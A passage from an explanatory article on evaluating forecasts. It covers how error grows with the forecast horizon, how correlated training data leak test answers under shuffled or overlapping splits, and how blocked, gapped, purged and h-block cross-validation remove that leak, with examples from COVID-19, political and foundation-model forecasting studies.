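| 3 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 14.6 |

Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones. The linear regression also used the weekday, holidays, the weather and Google searches for "flu". The two were equally accurate one day ahead. Exponential smoothing was far worse three days ahead, but it improved again at seven days.

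The rise and fall probably comes from the hospital's weekly rhythm, with Mondays busiest and weekends quietest. The weekday repeats after seven days but not after three. The regression uses the weekday as an input, so its error hardly changes over the week. At this hospital, accuracy barely fell over a week if the forecaster used the right inputs, and a one-day test could not have shown which method had them.

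Forecasts that repeat the last observed value from the same weekday lose accuracy in steps. *Prediction intervals* gives their typical error as $\sigma\sqrt{\lfloor (h-1)/m\rfloor+1}$, where $m$ is the length of the season and the brackets mean rounding down. With a weekly season, the error is constant for the first seven days, rises by 41 percent on the eighth, and stays at that level for the rest of the second week. A test covering only the first week would show no loss of accuracy.

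### Larger errors and more skill

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an unusually good record of forecasts, because dozens of teams submitted them to a single archive, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, before anyone knew the outcomes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Teams gave ranges with probabilities attached, and the weighted interval score measured how badly the ranges fitted the outcome, so lower scores are better.

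Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. Most of the increase came from outcomes above the forecast range, which suggests that the models underestimated the chance of a new wave. There was no clear overall difference in accuracy between 8 and 20 weeks, so error seems to have leveled off.

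Cramer and colleagues also scored a baseline that took last week's deaths as its central forecast for every later week. Its average score rose from 35.8 one week ahead to 70.1 four weeks ahead, a factor of 1.96, which is close to the factor of 2 that a random walk would give.

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Best model's score | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Best model's error relative to baseline | 30% lower | 43% lower |
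| Models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

The best score was 60 percent worse for forecasts four weeks ahead than for forecasts one week ahead, but its advantage over the baseline, called skill, grew. A hospital that orders supplies four weeks ahead needs the raw error to decide how much spare stock to keep. A health agency deciding whether to pay for a model needs the skill, because the baseline is free.

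*On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts* found much the same with a different baseline, which extends the current trend in deaths. One week ahead, the combined forecast published by the US Centers for Disease Control was no more accurate than this baseline for most weeks. Four weeks ahead, the combined forecast had smaller errors than the baseline. Someone who tested only one week ahead might have concluded that the forecasting effort was pointless.

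Whether skill rises or falls with the horizon can also depend on the baseline. In the autoregression, the best forecast's advantage over persistence grows with the horizon, while its advantage over always forecasting the mean shrinks to almost nothing. A report that skill increased with the horizon is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline.

The state of the epidemic affected accuracy about as much as the horizon did, so an error curve measured in a quiet period is a poor guide to accuracy in the next wave. The most accurate forecasts overall came from Cramer and colleagues' ensemble, which combined all the submitted forecasts. In its worst week, in January 2021, its average one-week-ahead score was 72.7, worse than the baseline's average four weeks ahead. In general the models forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. The models compared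 in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* largely agreed about the summer of 2020 but disagreed about the following winter, when some expected a seasonal rise and others a slow decline.

### What competition scores leave out

The best-known forecasting competition, M4, was run by Spyros Makridakis and compared many methods on 100,000 series. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting*, a review of the field, that its best entries combined forecasts from several methods. The official score doesn't show how error changed as forecasts reached further ahead, because it combined two measures of error that were each averaged over all the steps of a forecast. Two methods could get the same score when one was better at the first step and the other at the last.

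One of the two measures, the mean absolute scaled error, is also easy to misread. It divides a forecast's average error by the average error of a naive forecast within the training data. For a series without seasons, that naive forecast predicts one step ahead, and the divisor stays the same however far ahead the forecast being tested reaches.

On a pure random walk, no method can beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. If errors are divided by the naive method's one-step error, the naive forecast scores about 1 at one step ahead, about 2 at four steps ahead, and about 1.8 on average over the first six steps. A reader who takes any score above 1 to mean "worse than naive" would therefore reject the best possible forecast. To measure skill at a given horizon, a forecaster has to divide by the naive method's error at that same horizon.

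### Political forecasts over 25 years

Few people have measured how accurate forecasts are decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says this is partly because old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and because nobody may still be measuring the quantity reliably when the forecasts fall due.

An exception is a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in the subject, gave probabilities that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

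The scores below are Brier scores, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. The base-rate forecast gives every country or border the frequency with which such events actually occurred. This is a demanding baseline because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

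| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error rose two and a half times between 5 and 25 years. They did no better than the base rate at 5 years, but beat it by two thirds at 10 years and by half at 25. They had no advantage at 5 years because only one of the 42 nuclear questions had come true by then, so forecasting about 2 percent every time was nearly unbeatable. On borders, forecasters beat the base rate by about a third at 5 and 10 years but by only an eighth at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else. Skill fell at different rates on the two subjects, even with the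 same forecasters and method.

Raw error rose partly because the later questions were harder. The questions were cumulative, so more events had occurred after 25 years than after 5. If a share $p$ of the events occurs, the base-rate forecast has a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which grows as $p$ approaches one half. For nuclear weapons, $p$ was 2 percent after 5 years and 12 percent after 25. For borders, it rose from 10 to 23 percent.

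The forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in any five-year period, independently of the other periods, its chance over 25 years is $1-0.9^5$, or 41 percent. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who started from 10 percent or more mostly raised their estimates by less than this rule implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or doubted that the risk would stay constant.

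These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting, but they rest on little evidence. The 25-year nuclear score is based on 42 questions with five events, all involving India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they acknowledge that critics can call the questions easy and the period calm. Forecasts of election winners 25 years ahead would presumably be much less accurate.

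### Extrapolating from a short test

A test that covers four weeks supports claims about forecasts up to four weeks ahead, under similar conditions. A claim about forecasts 20 weeks ahead also needs an assumption about how the error grows, and that assumption is hard to check with a short test.

The COVID-19 figures make a good exercise. Set the one-week error to 1, so that the four-week error is 1.76. Four familiar curves pass exactly through both points:

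| How the error grows | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, like a stationary autoregression | 1 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 2.4 |
| As a power of the horizon ($h^{0.41}$) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 3.4 |
| By the same amount every week | 1 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 5.8 |
| By the same percentage every week | 1 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 36 |

Results for the second week would hardly help to choose between the curves, because the first two differ by less than 2 percent at that point and all four lie within about 12 percent of each other. By week 20, the highest is fifteen times the lowest. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, so the power curve came closest. This comparison is rough, because the figure of 1.76 comes from all the teams. Nobody could have picked that curve from the first four weeks alone. The last curve was also plausible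 in advance, because epidemics and chaotic systems both start with growth by a constant percentage.

Tetlock and colleagues faced the same problem when they extended their error curves to 50 and 100 years. They fitted

$$\text{Brier}(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/\alpha)^{-\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the number of years ahead, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how soon and how sharply the error rises. On this curve, the nuclear specialists would still beat a 50–50 guess a century ahead, while forecasts of border changes would be no better than 50–50 soon after 50 years.

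The fit uses two parameters for each group, and the data cover only three horizons. A curve of this form through the specialists' scores of 0.02 at 5 years and 0.05 at 25 gives about 0.11 at 100 years, while a straight line through the same two points gives 0.16. Rounding in the scores also affects the result. The curve gives 0.14 if the unrounded scores were 0.016 and 0.054, and 0.08 if they were 0.024 and 0.046. All of these beat 0.25, but that is a weak test, because a forecast that no country would ever go nuclear scored 0.12 at 25 years.

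The formula also fails at long horizons. Its error approaches 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, although any forecaster can score 0.25 by always saying 50 percent. Tetlock and colleagues accept that a convincing case would take more than a fitted curve. They expect such projections to fail if the rate of events changes, for example if border changes suddenly surge.

In 1997, proliferation specialists and other forecasters also estimated the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the first 10 years, the specialists' average was 5 percent and the others' was 13 percent. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. For 100 years, the two groups gave 40 and 42 percent. The specialists' better short-range score doesn't help in choosing between two such similar estimates, and the 100-year period doesn't end until 2097.

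## How do correlated training data give away the test answers?

Dependence leakage can make a model look too accurate even when it is tested at the right horizon. Information about the test answers usually leaks through training points right next to the test point, targets that add up several days, input windows that cross the split, or other series that cover the test period.

### Copying the day next door

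Suppose again that the data follow the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$, and that a forecaster needs forecasts seven days ahead. The best possible forecast has a mean squared error of 0.77γ. If the forecaster shuffles the days into five folds, each neighbour of a test day has a four in five chance of being in the training folds. The model therefore trains on both the day before and the day after for about 64 percent of test days, and on neither for only about 4 percent.

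A model that could use both neighbours would not need to forecast at all. It could interpolate, and for this series the best interpolation and its error are

$$\hat y_t = \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi^2}\left(y_{t-1}+y_{t+1}\right), \qquad \text{MSE} = \gamma\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2} \approx 0.105\,\gamma.$$

The error averaged over all test days is about 0.12γ, less than a sixth of the lowest error a real seven-day forecast can have.

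The model's inputs for 10 March still stop at 3 March, but it can get the temperatures of 9 and 11 March from its training rows, each of which pairs some inputs with an answer. If the inputs are the seven latest known temperatures, the row for 9 March has those from 24 February to 2 March, and the row for 10 March has those from 25 February to 3 March. Six of the seven days are the same, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training row will often copy the temperature of 9 March. Whenever it does, its expected squared error is only 0.20γ, the same as when forecasting one day ahead by repeating the last value.

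A model can use a neighbouring training row to predict a test answer only if the inputs let it identify that row and the row's answer is close to the test answer. Slowly changing data usually meet both conditions, and an input such as the calendar date makes the row even easier to identify.

Inria's *Non i.i.d. data*, a lesson on the scikit-learn machine-learning library, uses a decision tree to estimate Chevron's share price from the same-day prices of four other energy companies. A decision tree sorts rows into small groups by yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Under repeated random splits, the tree has an average $R^2$ of 0.95. When it trains on the first 75 percent of the period and predicts the rest, its $R^2$ is −2.18, far worse than always predicting the average price. The lesson explains that under random splits, the tree can output a price it memorised from the day before and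 be close to the correct one without having learned anything.

Leakage explains only part of that collapse. A decision tree can't predict a price outside the range of its training data, so it would fail on a later period with new price levels even without leakage. The lesson also leaves out one quarter of a year at a time, which gives an average $R^2$ of −0.83. Part of that drop comes from $R^2$ itself, which compares the errors with the spread of the test data. A share price usually varies less within a quarter than over several years, so the same error in dollars gives a lower $R^2$.

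*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) shows the same confusion in a much larger dataset. It estimates a Canadian icebreaker's fuel use from the ship's speed and draft and the wind and waves, using about 3.9 million records taken one second apart. With a random split, nearly every test record has training records from moments earlier and later. Random forest and XGBoost, two models built from many decision trees, had $R^2$ values of 0.99 and 0.98 on a random split, but −0.36 and −0.10 on a chronological split of the same records.

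The linear models in that study did better on the chronological split than on the random one, so someone who chose a model by the random split would have picked the wrong kind. Chittamuru and colleagues found that most earlier studies of ship fuel used random splits, including one of an oil tanker that reached an $R^2$ of 0.9977 with just over four days of records. Their own data run from August to June, though, so changes in conditions probably explain some of the gap between the two splits.

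Tree models are affected most because they can store individual rows. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested this without any time order by adding copies of test rows to the training data of 2,047 classification datasets. With 10 percent duplicates, scores rose most for single decision trees, followed by nearest-neighbour models. They rose least for logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple methods that summarise the data in a few numbers. In 14 datasets with a real time order, Roth found that random cross-validation raised the average score by 0.023, a modest bias on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

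The leak can be small in forecasting too. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) compares four ways of testing one tree-based model of solar output. Shuffled 10-fold cross-validation gave an error of 11.02 percent, and three designs that respect time gave 11.61 to 11.69 percent, so the shuffled error was about 6 percent too low in relative terms. When the model used weather inputs alone, the errors from the four designs were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other. The full set of inputs also included past output and daily figures, which neighbouring hours share, so only the full set gave the model a good way to match a test hour to its neighbours in the training data.

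### Answers that add up several days

Many forecasts predict a total over a period, such as a shop's sales over the next month or an investment's return over the next 20 days. The dataset usually has one row per day, so the answers in adjacent rows overlap. With 20-day totals, the answer in Monday's row covers the 20 days starting on Tuesday, and the answer in Tuesday's row covers the 20 days starting on Wednesday, so the two share 19 days.

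This creates correlation even when the daily values are completely independent. If each answer adds up $H$ independent values, two answers $d$ steps apart have correlation

$$\text{corr}(Y_t, Y_{t+d}) = \frac{H-d}{H} \quad \text{for } d < H,$$

and zero from $d = H$ on. With $H = 20$, adjacent answers have a correlation of 0.95.

In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) built a test in which the true skill is known to be zero. Li generated 3,000 steps of pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution to stand for daily returns. The task was to predict the sum of the next 20 returns, which past returns cannot predict. The inputs were four running averages of past returns, in which a return 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps old had half the weight of the newest. These averages change slowly, so rows close in time have similar inputs. The model memorised the training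 data. For each prediction, it found the training row with the most similar inputs and copied its answer. Li scored it by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, averaged over eight runs with fresh noise.

| Test design | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold, 20 steps removed on each side of the test block | 0.000 | 0.012 |
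| Ten successive test blocks, training only on earlier data | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20 percent held out | +0.044 | 0.028 |

In stock prediction, a genuine correlation of 0.32 with future returns would be worth a fortune. Here all of it came from shuffling.

Contiguous 5-fold splits the data into five unbroken blocks of 600 steps. Like the shuffled version, it trains on 80 percent of the data each time, and most of its folds train on data from after the test period. But far fewer of its test rows have a close training neighbour. Only the 19 rows nearest to each edge that touches training data have answers that overlap with a training answer. The five blocks have eight such edges, so the overlap affects 152 rows, or about 5 percent of the total, compared with practically every row under shuffling.

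Li then measured the effect of distance directly by removing all training rows within a given number of steps of each test row and scoring the model again. The last column below is the correlation, calculated with the formula above, between the test answer and the closest answer still in the training data.

| Steps removed on each side | Reported correlation | Correlation with the closest remaining answer |
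|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.340 | 0.95 |
| 2 | +0.134 | 0.85 |
| 4 | +0.071 | 0.75 |
| 6 | +0.040 | 0.65 |
| 8 | +0.023 | 0.55 |
| 10 | +0.012 | 0.45 |
| 12 | +0.004 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 0.000 | 0.25 |
| 16 or more | about 0 | 0.15 or less |

The false skill stays well below the values in the last column because the row with the most similar inputs is often not the closest in time. With no rows removed, a correlation of 0.34 roughly means that the copied answer shared a third of its 20 returns with the true one. Once the closest rows are removed, the model mostly picks rows from unrelated periods, and the false skill disappears a few steps before the overlap does.

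Li also proved a general limit. Let $\delta$ be the distance from a test point to the nearest training point after it, and let $M$ be the largest possible size of the error measure. The average bias from training on later data is then at most

$$2M\,\beta(\delta),$$

where $\beta(\delta)$ measures how strongly the series up to one moment depends on the series from $\delta$ steps later. It is zero if the two are independent. The amount of later training data doesn't appear in the formula, only its distance. The limit covers the worst possible model, and many models stay far below it. Li notes that this is why ordinary cross-validation can be valid for some autoregressive models, even though their data are correlated.

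The figure of 0.34 is specific to this model, these inputs and 20-step totals, so it is a poor guide to the size of the leak in a sales forecast. The noise experiment is useful because Li's noise never changed, which leaves leakage as the only explanation for the result. With real data, a drop in accuracy between a shuffled and a chronological test could come from leakage or from a change in conditions, as in the ship study.

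The drawback of the clean designs is that their estimates are noisy, as the last row of the first table shows, because 600 steps of held-out data contain only 30 non-overlapping 20-step totals. The standard error of 0.028 over eight runs implies that a single run would typically miss the true value of zero by about 0.08.

Overlapping answers can leak test information into training even when all the training rows come before all the test rows. Suppose training stops with the row for step 2,400. The answer in that row is the sum over steps 2,401 to 2,420, which a forecaster at step 2,400 could not know for another 20 steps. The first test row, for step 2,401, shares 19 of those 20 values. Dropping the last few training rows can fix this, but the problem is easy to miss because a split by date seems to keep the training and test data separate.

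### Windows cut before the split

Neural networks for time series usually take a fixed stretch of past values, called a window, as input. Sliding the window along the series produces the training examples. Two consecutive windows of length $L$ that start $s$ steps apart share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their values. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses windows of 700 readings that start one step apart, so they overlap by 99.86 percent. If such windows are split at random, most test windows have a near-copy in the training set. Across 1,306 runs with random splits, the classifiers' precision tended to rise with the overlap, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.39.

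What a window leaks depends on how the split is made:

- If the programmer cuts the windows and then shuffles them, near-copies end up on both sides. This is copying the day next door again, in a stronger form.
- If the test set is an unbroken block with training data on both sides, the training windows just after the block contain test days among their inputs. The model sees the answers, but as inputs for predicting something later.
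- If the test set is simply the last part of the series, the first test windows reach back into the training period. This is harmless, since a real forecaster would have those values too.

Splitting the raw series into separate chunks before cutting any windows prevents leakage through the first two routes. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does this for machine-fault data.

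Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how cutting windows before splitting the data affects the forecast error. They used one series of 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017 and one model, a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence value by value and carries a running summary forward. In the leaky version, they cut windows from the whole series and then split them. In the clean version, they split the series first and cut windows separately inside each part. They ran each version ten times. The table shows the percentage by which the typical error was lower in the leaky version, so positive numbers mean the leaky score looked too good.

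| Window (days) | Days ahead | 80/20 split | 70/10/20 split | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5 | 1.6 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 20.5 |

The columns are ordered as we would expect. Both single splits test on the end of the series, where cutting windows before the split leaks almost nothing, and their differences stay within about 5 percent in either direction. In 10-fold cross-validation, most test blocks have training data on both sides, and the differences are larger in every case.

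The 20 percent figure is harder to accept as a measure of leakage. The folds in this comparison were unbroken blocks of about 146 days. For each test block, only about a dozen of the roughly 1,300 training windows contain any test days. These windows come right after the block, and none has a test day as its answer. So few windows seem unlikely to cut the error by a fifth. The two versions also don't score quite the same days, because cutting windows inside each fold leaves its first ten days without a complete window, and those days drop out of the test.

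The runs were also noisy. For forecasts two days ahead, the clean 10-fold error averaged 2.09 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.47 between runs, about 40 times that of the leaky version. The leaky 10-fold error was lower two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), even though weather is harder to predict further ahead. This suggests that differences between training runs or settings were as large as some of the effects in the table. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that short windows make leakage worse, but among the three one-day set-ups, the 10-fold gain was largest for the middle window.

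Albelali and Ahmed used only one temperature series, so we can't tell whether the effect depends on the weather's smoothness, the strong yearly cycle or the small dataset. They also used only one kind of network, so we can't tell how a model that memorises more would behave. They call for tests on energy, financial and clinical data and on newer architectures. Their results support only the claim that cutting windows early matters little for one split at the end of a series and can matter more for 10-fold cross-validation. They don't justify applying the exact percentages to other data.

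### Other series that lived through the same events

So far, the training and test data have come from the same series. Since about 2023, researchers have also built time-series foundation models, which are networks trained once on a huge collection of series from many fields and then used on new series without further fitting. Testers commonly hold out whole series, so the training data contain no values from the test series. They can still contain information about the test period, because other training series cover the same dates.

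Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, call this indirect leakage. A pandemic or a financial crisis affects many series at once. A model trained on the German share index through the crash of early 2020 has learned how the crash unfolded, and it can apply that pattern to the American index over the same weeks. They distinguish this from direct leakage, in which the training collection contains the test data themselves. Direct leakage is already hard to avoid. They traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6 percent had never been used to train any of them.

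The clearest demonstration is a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz, which Meyer and colleagues describe. It tested forecasts of metro passenger numbers in Madrid after training on bus, road and train figures, without any metro data. The average error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43 percent lower, when they continued through it. This is close to the most favourable case for a leak, because nearly every training series moved with the metro.

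Meyer and colleagues then tested a case in which correlated series made up a smaller share of the training data. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 484 series, seven of which were share indices other than the S&P 500. In one version these indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through December 2020. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. Until the start of May, the version whose training data included the crash in other indices had an average error of about 190 index points, against 217 for the other version, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that, both had an average error of about 108 points.

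A 12 percent advantage from about 1,600 of more than 205,000 data points is striking, but the evidence for it is limited. The ten runs had different random starting points, so they show how much training varies, but they all cover one crash and one index. One run, in which the error fell by 37 percent, accounts for a third of the total gain. Meyer and colleagues also tuned the two versions on different half-years, so the tuning may explain some of the difference. They say the size of this leak in real foundation models is largely unknown.

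Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied released models and found a much smaller effect. Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, was trained on daily records from some American rain gauges but not others in the same network. The paper compared its forecasts for the two groups over the same years, 2010 to 2014. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Five models that had trained on neither group also did worse on those gauges, so rainfall there was probably harder to predict. After a correction for difficulty, the data are consistent with an advantage of at most 5 to 6 percent from training on a gauge. The study could reliably detect only advantages of 11.5 percent or more.

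This result doesn't contradict the Madrid and S&P 500 experiments. Half the gauges outside the training files were within 39 kilometres of one inside them, and the two groups recorded many of the same storms. If Chronos learned about those storms from neighbouring gauges, that helped its forecasts for both groups, so comparing them wouldn't show the benefit. The 5 to 6 percent is a limit only on the additional benefit of training on a gauge's own record.

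A second experiment by Yang and colleagues tested leakage between series more directly. They trained several models further on rainfall data to which they had added near-copies of certain records, or blends of those records with others, but never the records themselves. They then counted how many exposures to these altered versions each model needed before its forecasts of the originals noticeably improved. TimesFM, a foundation model from Google, needed about 20 exposures to the blends or about 40 to the near-copies. Chronos showed no clear gain from either after 320 exposures. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's original training almost never included a given full window even once.

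Whether cross-series leakage matters in practice therefore seems to depend on the model and on how many related series its training data contain. A rain gauge has only a few closely related series, but a worldwide crash appears in thousands, so the training data may include the crash far more often than any single storm. Nobody has yet measured leakage from such a crash in a released model.

Training and test data can also contain the same process at different time steps. Chronos was trained on solar-power records from every American state at five-minute and hourly steps, and GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, contains such records for Alabama at steps from ten minutes to a week. Some developers treat versions of a series at different time steps as independent data, but Meyer and colleagues argue that they should count as the same data, since a model that recognises a trend in hourly values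 should recognise it in daily ones.

Meyer and colleagues propose that every test observation should date from after the latest training data of any model in the comparison, which rules out shared shocks as well as memorised values. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran such a test in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), with forecasts starting on 1 January 2026, after the release of all six foundation models they compared. Foundation models still won clearly in five of seven groups of series. Their largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where their error was 28 percent lower than that of the best classical method. Visits to Wikipedia pages also make up the bulk of TimesFM's training data.

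No answers leaked there, because the visits had not happened yet. The score is fair for someone who forecasts Wikipedia traffic, because they would have the same advantage in real use. But it is a poor reason to choose TimesFM for electricity, since a classical method ranked first on the Danish grid data in the same test.

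## What do blocks and gaps do, and how long should a gap be?

Forecasters keep test and training data apart by testing on unbroken stretches of time, deleting the training points nearest to the test points, or both. Deleting points leaves the tested model with less training data than the model used for actual forecasts, which learns from every point.

The examples below use a series of 1,000 points, and most of them use the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.9$.

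### Ways to separate test and training data

In blocked K-fold cross-validation, each fold is an unbroken stretch of data, as in the contiguous 5-fold design in Li's noise experiment. With five blocks of 200, each model trains on 800 points, and only the test points near the edges of a block are close to training data. In the autoregression, shuffling could cut the error seven days ahead from 0.77γ to 0.12γ, but with blocks it falls only to about 0.75γ. Blocks alone remove almost all of the leak in this series because its memory is short compared with a block.

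A gap removes the training points closest to the edges of the test block. If we delete 20 points on each side, a middle fold trains on 1,000 − 200 − 40 = 760 points. The first and last folds have training data on only one side, so they train on 780. In the autoregression, the gap brings the error back to 0.77γ.

Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced h-block cross-validation in 1994. It tests on one point at a time, deletes a fixed number of points on each side of it, trains on the rest, and repeats this for every point in the series. (The $h$ in the name is the length of the gap, not the forecast horizon, so we write $g$ for the gap.) With $g = 20$, each model trains on 959 points, but there are 1,000 models to fit. Racine (1997), in *Feasible Cross-Validatory Model Selection for General Stationary Processes*, found a shortcut for least-squares models that gives identical results, with calculation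 that grows in proportion to the length of the series instead of its square. Most machine-learning models have no such shortcut. For those, Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2023), in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting*, describe testing only a random sample of the points, each with its own model and its own gap.

Burman, Chow and Nolan wanted $g$ to be a fixed share of the series, which can shrink the training set a lot. They therefore added a correction:

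$$\text{CV}^* = \text{CV} + \left(E_{\text{full}} - E_{\text{reduced}}\right).$$

$E_{\text{full}}$ is the error, over the whole series, of a model fitted to the whole series. $E_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average error, also over the whole series, of the models fitted to the reduced training sets.

Suppose the data are independent with a noise variance of 1, the model is a linear regression with 20 coefficients, and $g$ is 250. For a test point in the middle, the model trains on only 499 points, and its expected error on new data is about 1.040. A model fitted to all 1,000 points has an error of 0.980 on those points, because it has partly fitted their noise. The models trained with gaps have an average error of 1.000 over the whole series, so the correction is 0.980 − 1.000 = −0.020. Adding it to 1.040 gives 1.020, the error on new data of a model trained on all 1,000 points. Cooper, Simpson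 and colleagues (2023) note in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* that corrections of this kind are usually very small, and many forecasters leave them out.

Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, widened the test set from one point to a block of $2v+1$ points and kept the gaps of $g$ points on each side. This design is called hv-block cross-validation. The test block moves along the series one point at a time, so successive blocks overlap. In a series of 1,000 points with $v = 100$ and $g = 20$, the block has 800 possible positions, and when it is near the middle, the model trains on 759 points.

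Modified cross-validation keeps the random folds and deletes every training point that lies too close to a test point. This can remove most of the training data. Suppose the test set is a random fold of 200 points out of 1,000, and we delete the five neighbours on each side of every test point. A point stays in the training set only if it and its ten neighbours are all outside the test fold, which has a probability of about $0.8^{11}$, or 8.6 percent. That leaves about 86 training points. With 20 neighbours on each side, the probability falls to about $0.8^{41}$, and usually no training data remain.

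The loss of training data comes from testing a single model on 200 scattered points. Babii and colleagues also use random test points, but they fit a separate model for each one, so each model loses only the points around its own test point. The name "modified cross-validation" can mislead, because Hall, Lahiri and Polzehl (1995), in *On Bandwidth Choice in Nonparametric Regression*, use it for a design that tests one point per model, which is h-block without the correction.

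In finance, these gaps are usually called purging and embargo, terms from a 2018 book by Marcos López de Prado. Suppose each row's answer is the total of the next 20 days, and the test block is rows 401 to 600. The test answers then cover days 402 to 620. Purging deletes the training rows whose answers include any of those days, which are rows 382 to 400 and 601 to 619.

An embargo deletes further rows after the test block. The answer in row 620 shares no days with any test answer, but if its inputs include a 30-day average, that average covers days 591 to 620, which are part of the test answers. An embargo of 30 more rows, up to row 649, removes this overlap. Rows before the test block don't have this problem, because their inputs reach further into the past. Li treats purging and embargo as the same operation, since both increase the distance between test and training data.

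| Design (1,000 points) | Models fitted | Test points per model | Training points, middle of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | 5 | 200 | 800 |
| Blocked 5-fold | 5 | 200 | 800 |
| Blocked 5-fold, gap of 20 | 5 | 200 | 760 |
| Blocked 5-fold, purging for 20-day totals and embargo of 30 | 5 | 200 | 732 |
| h-block, gap of 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 959 |
| hv-block, blocks of 201, gap of 20 | 800 | 201 | 759 |
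| Modified 5-fold, 5 neighbours deleted | 5 | 200 | about 86 |
| Modified 5-fold, 20 neighbours deleted | 5 | 200 | almost none |

### Why distance removes the leak

The leak has a simple form when the task is to estimate a smooth curve from noisy values. Write $f_k$ for the true curve at point $k$, $y_k$ for the noisy value there, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, and $\hat y_k$ for an estimate made without using $y_k$. The expected squared error in the test is then

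$$E\left[(\hat y_k - y_k)^2\right] = E\left[(\hat y_k - f_k)^2\right] + \sigma^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat y_k, y_k).$$

The first term is the estimate's error against the true curve, and the second is noise that no estimate can avoid. The covariance is zero if the noise is independent from point to point. Leaving out the test point is therefore enough for independent data but not for correlated data, as Carmack, Spence and Schucany (2011) point out in *Generalized Correlated Cross-Validation (GCCV)*.

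Suppose the true curve is flat, the noise is the autoregression with variance 1, and the estimate is the average of the two neighbouring values. The estimate's mean squared error against the true curve is 0.905, and its covariance with the left-out value is 0.9, so the measured test error is 0.905 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.105. On a fresh value from far away, the error would be 1.905. If we delete 20 points on each side, the estimate uses values 21 steps away, and the covariance falls to $0.9^{21}$, or about 0.11.

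A more general argument covers any model and any bounded measure of error, provided the series is mixing, meaning that its past and future approach independence as the time between them grows. The mixing coefficient $\beta(d)$ measures how far the series up to some moment is from being independent of the series from $d$ steps later. It is the largest difference, over all events involving these two stretches, between an event's probability and the probability it would have if the stretches were independent.

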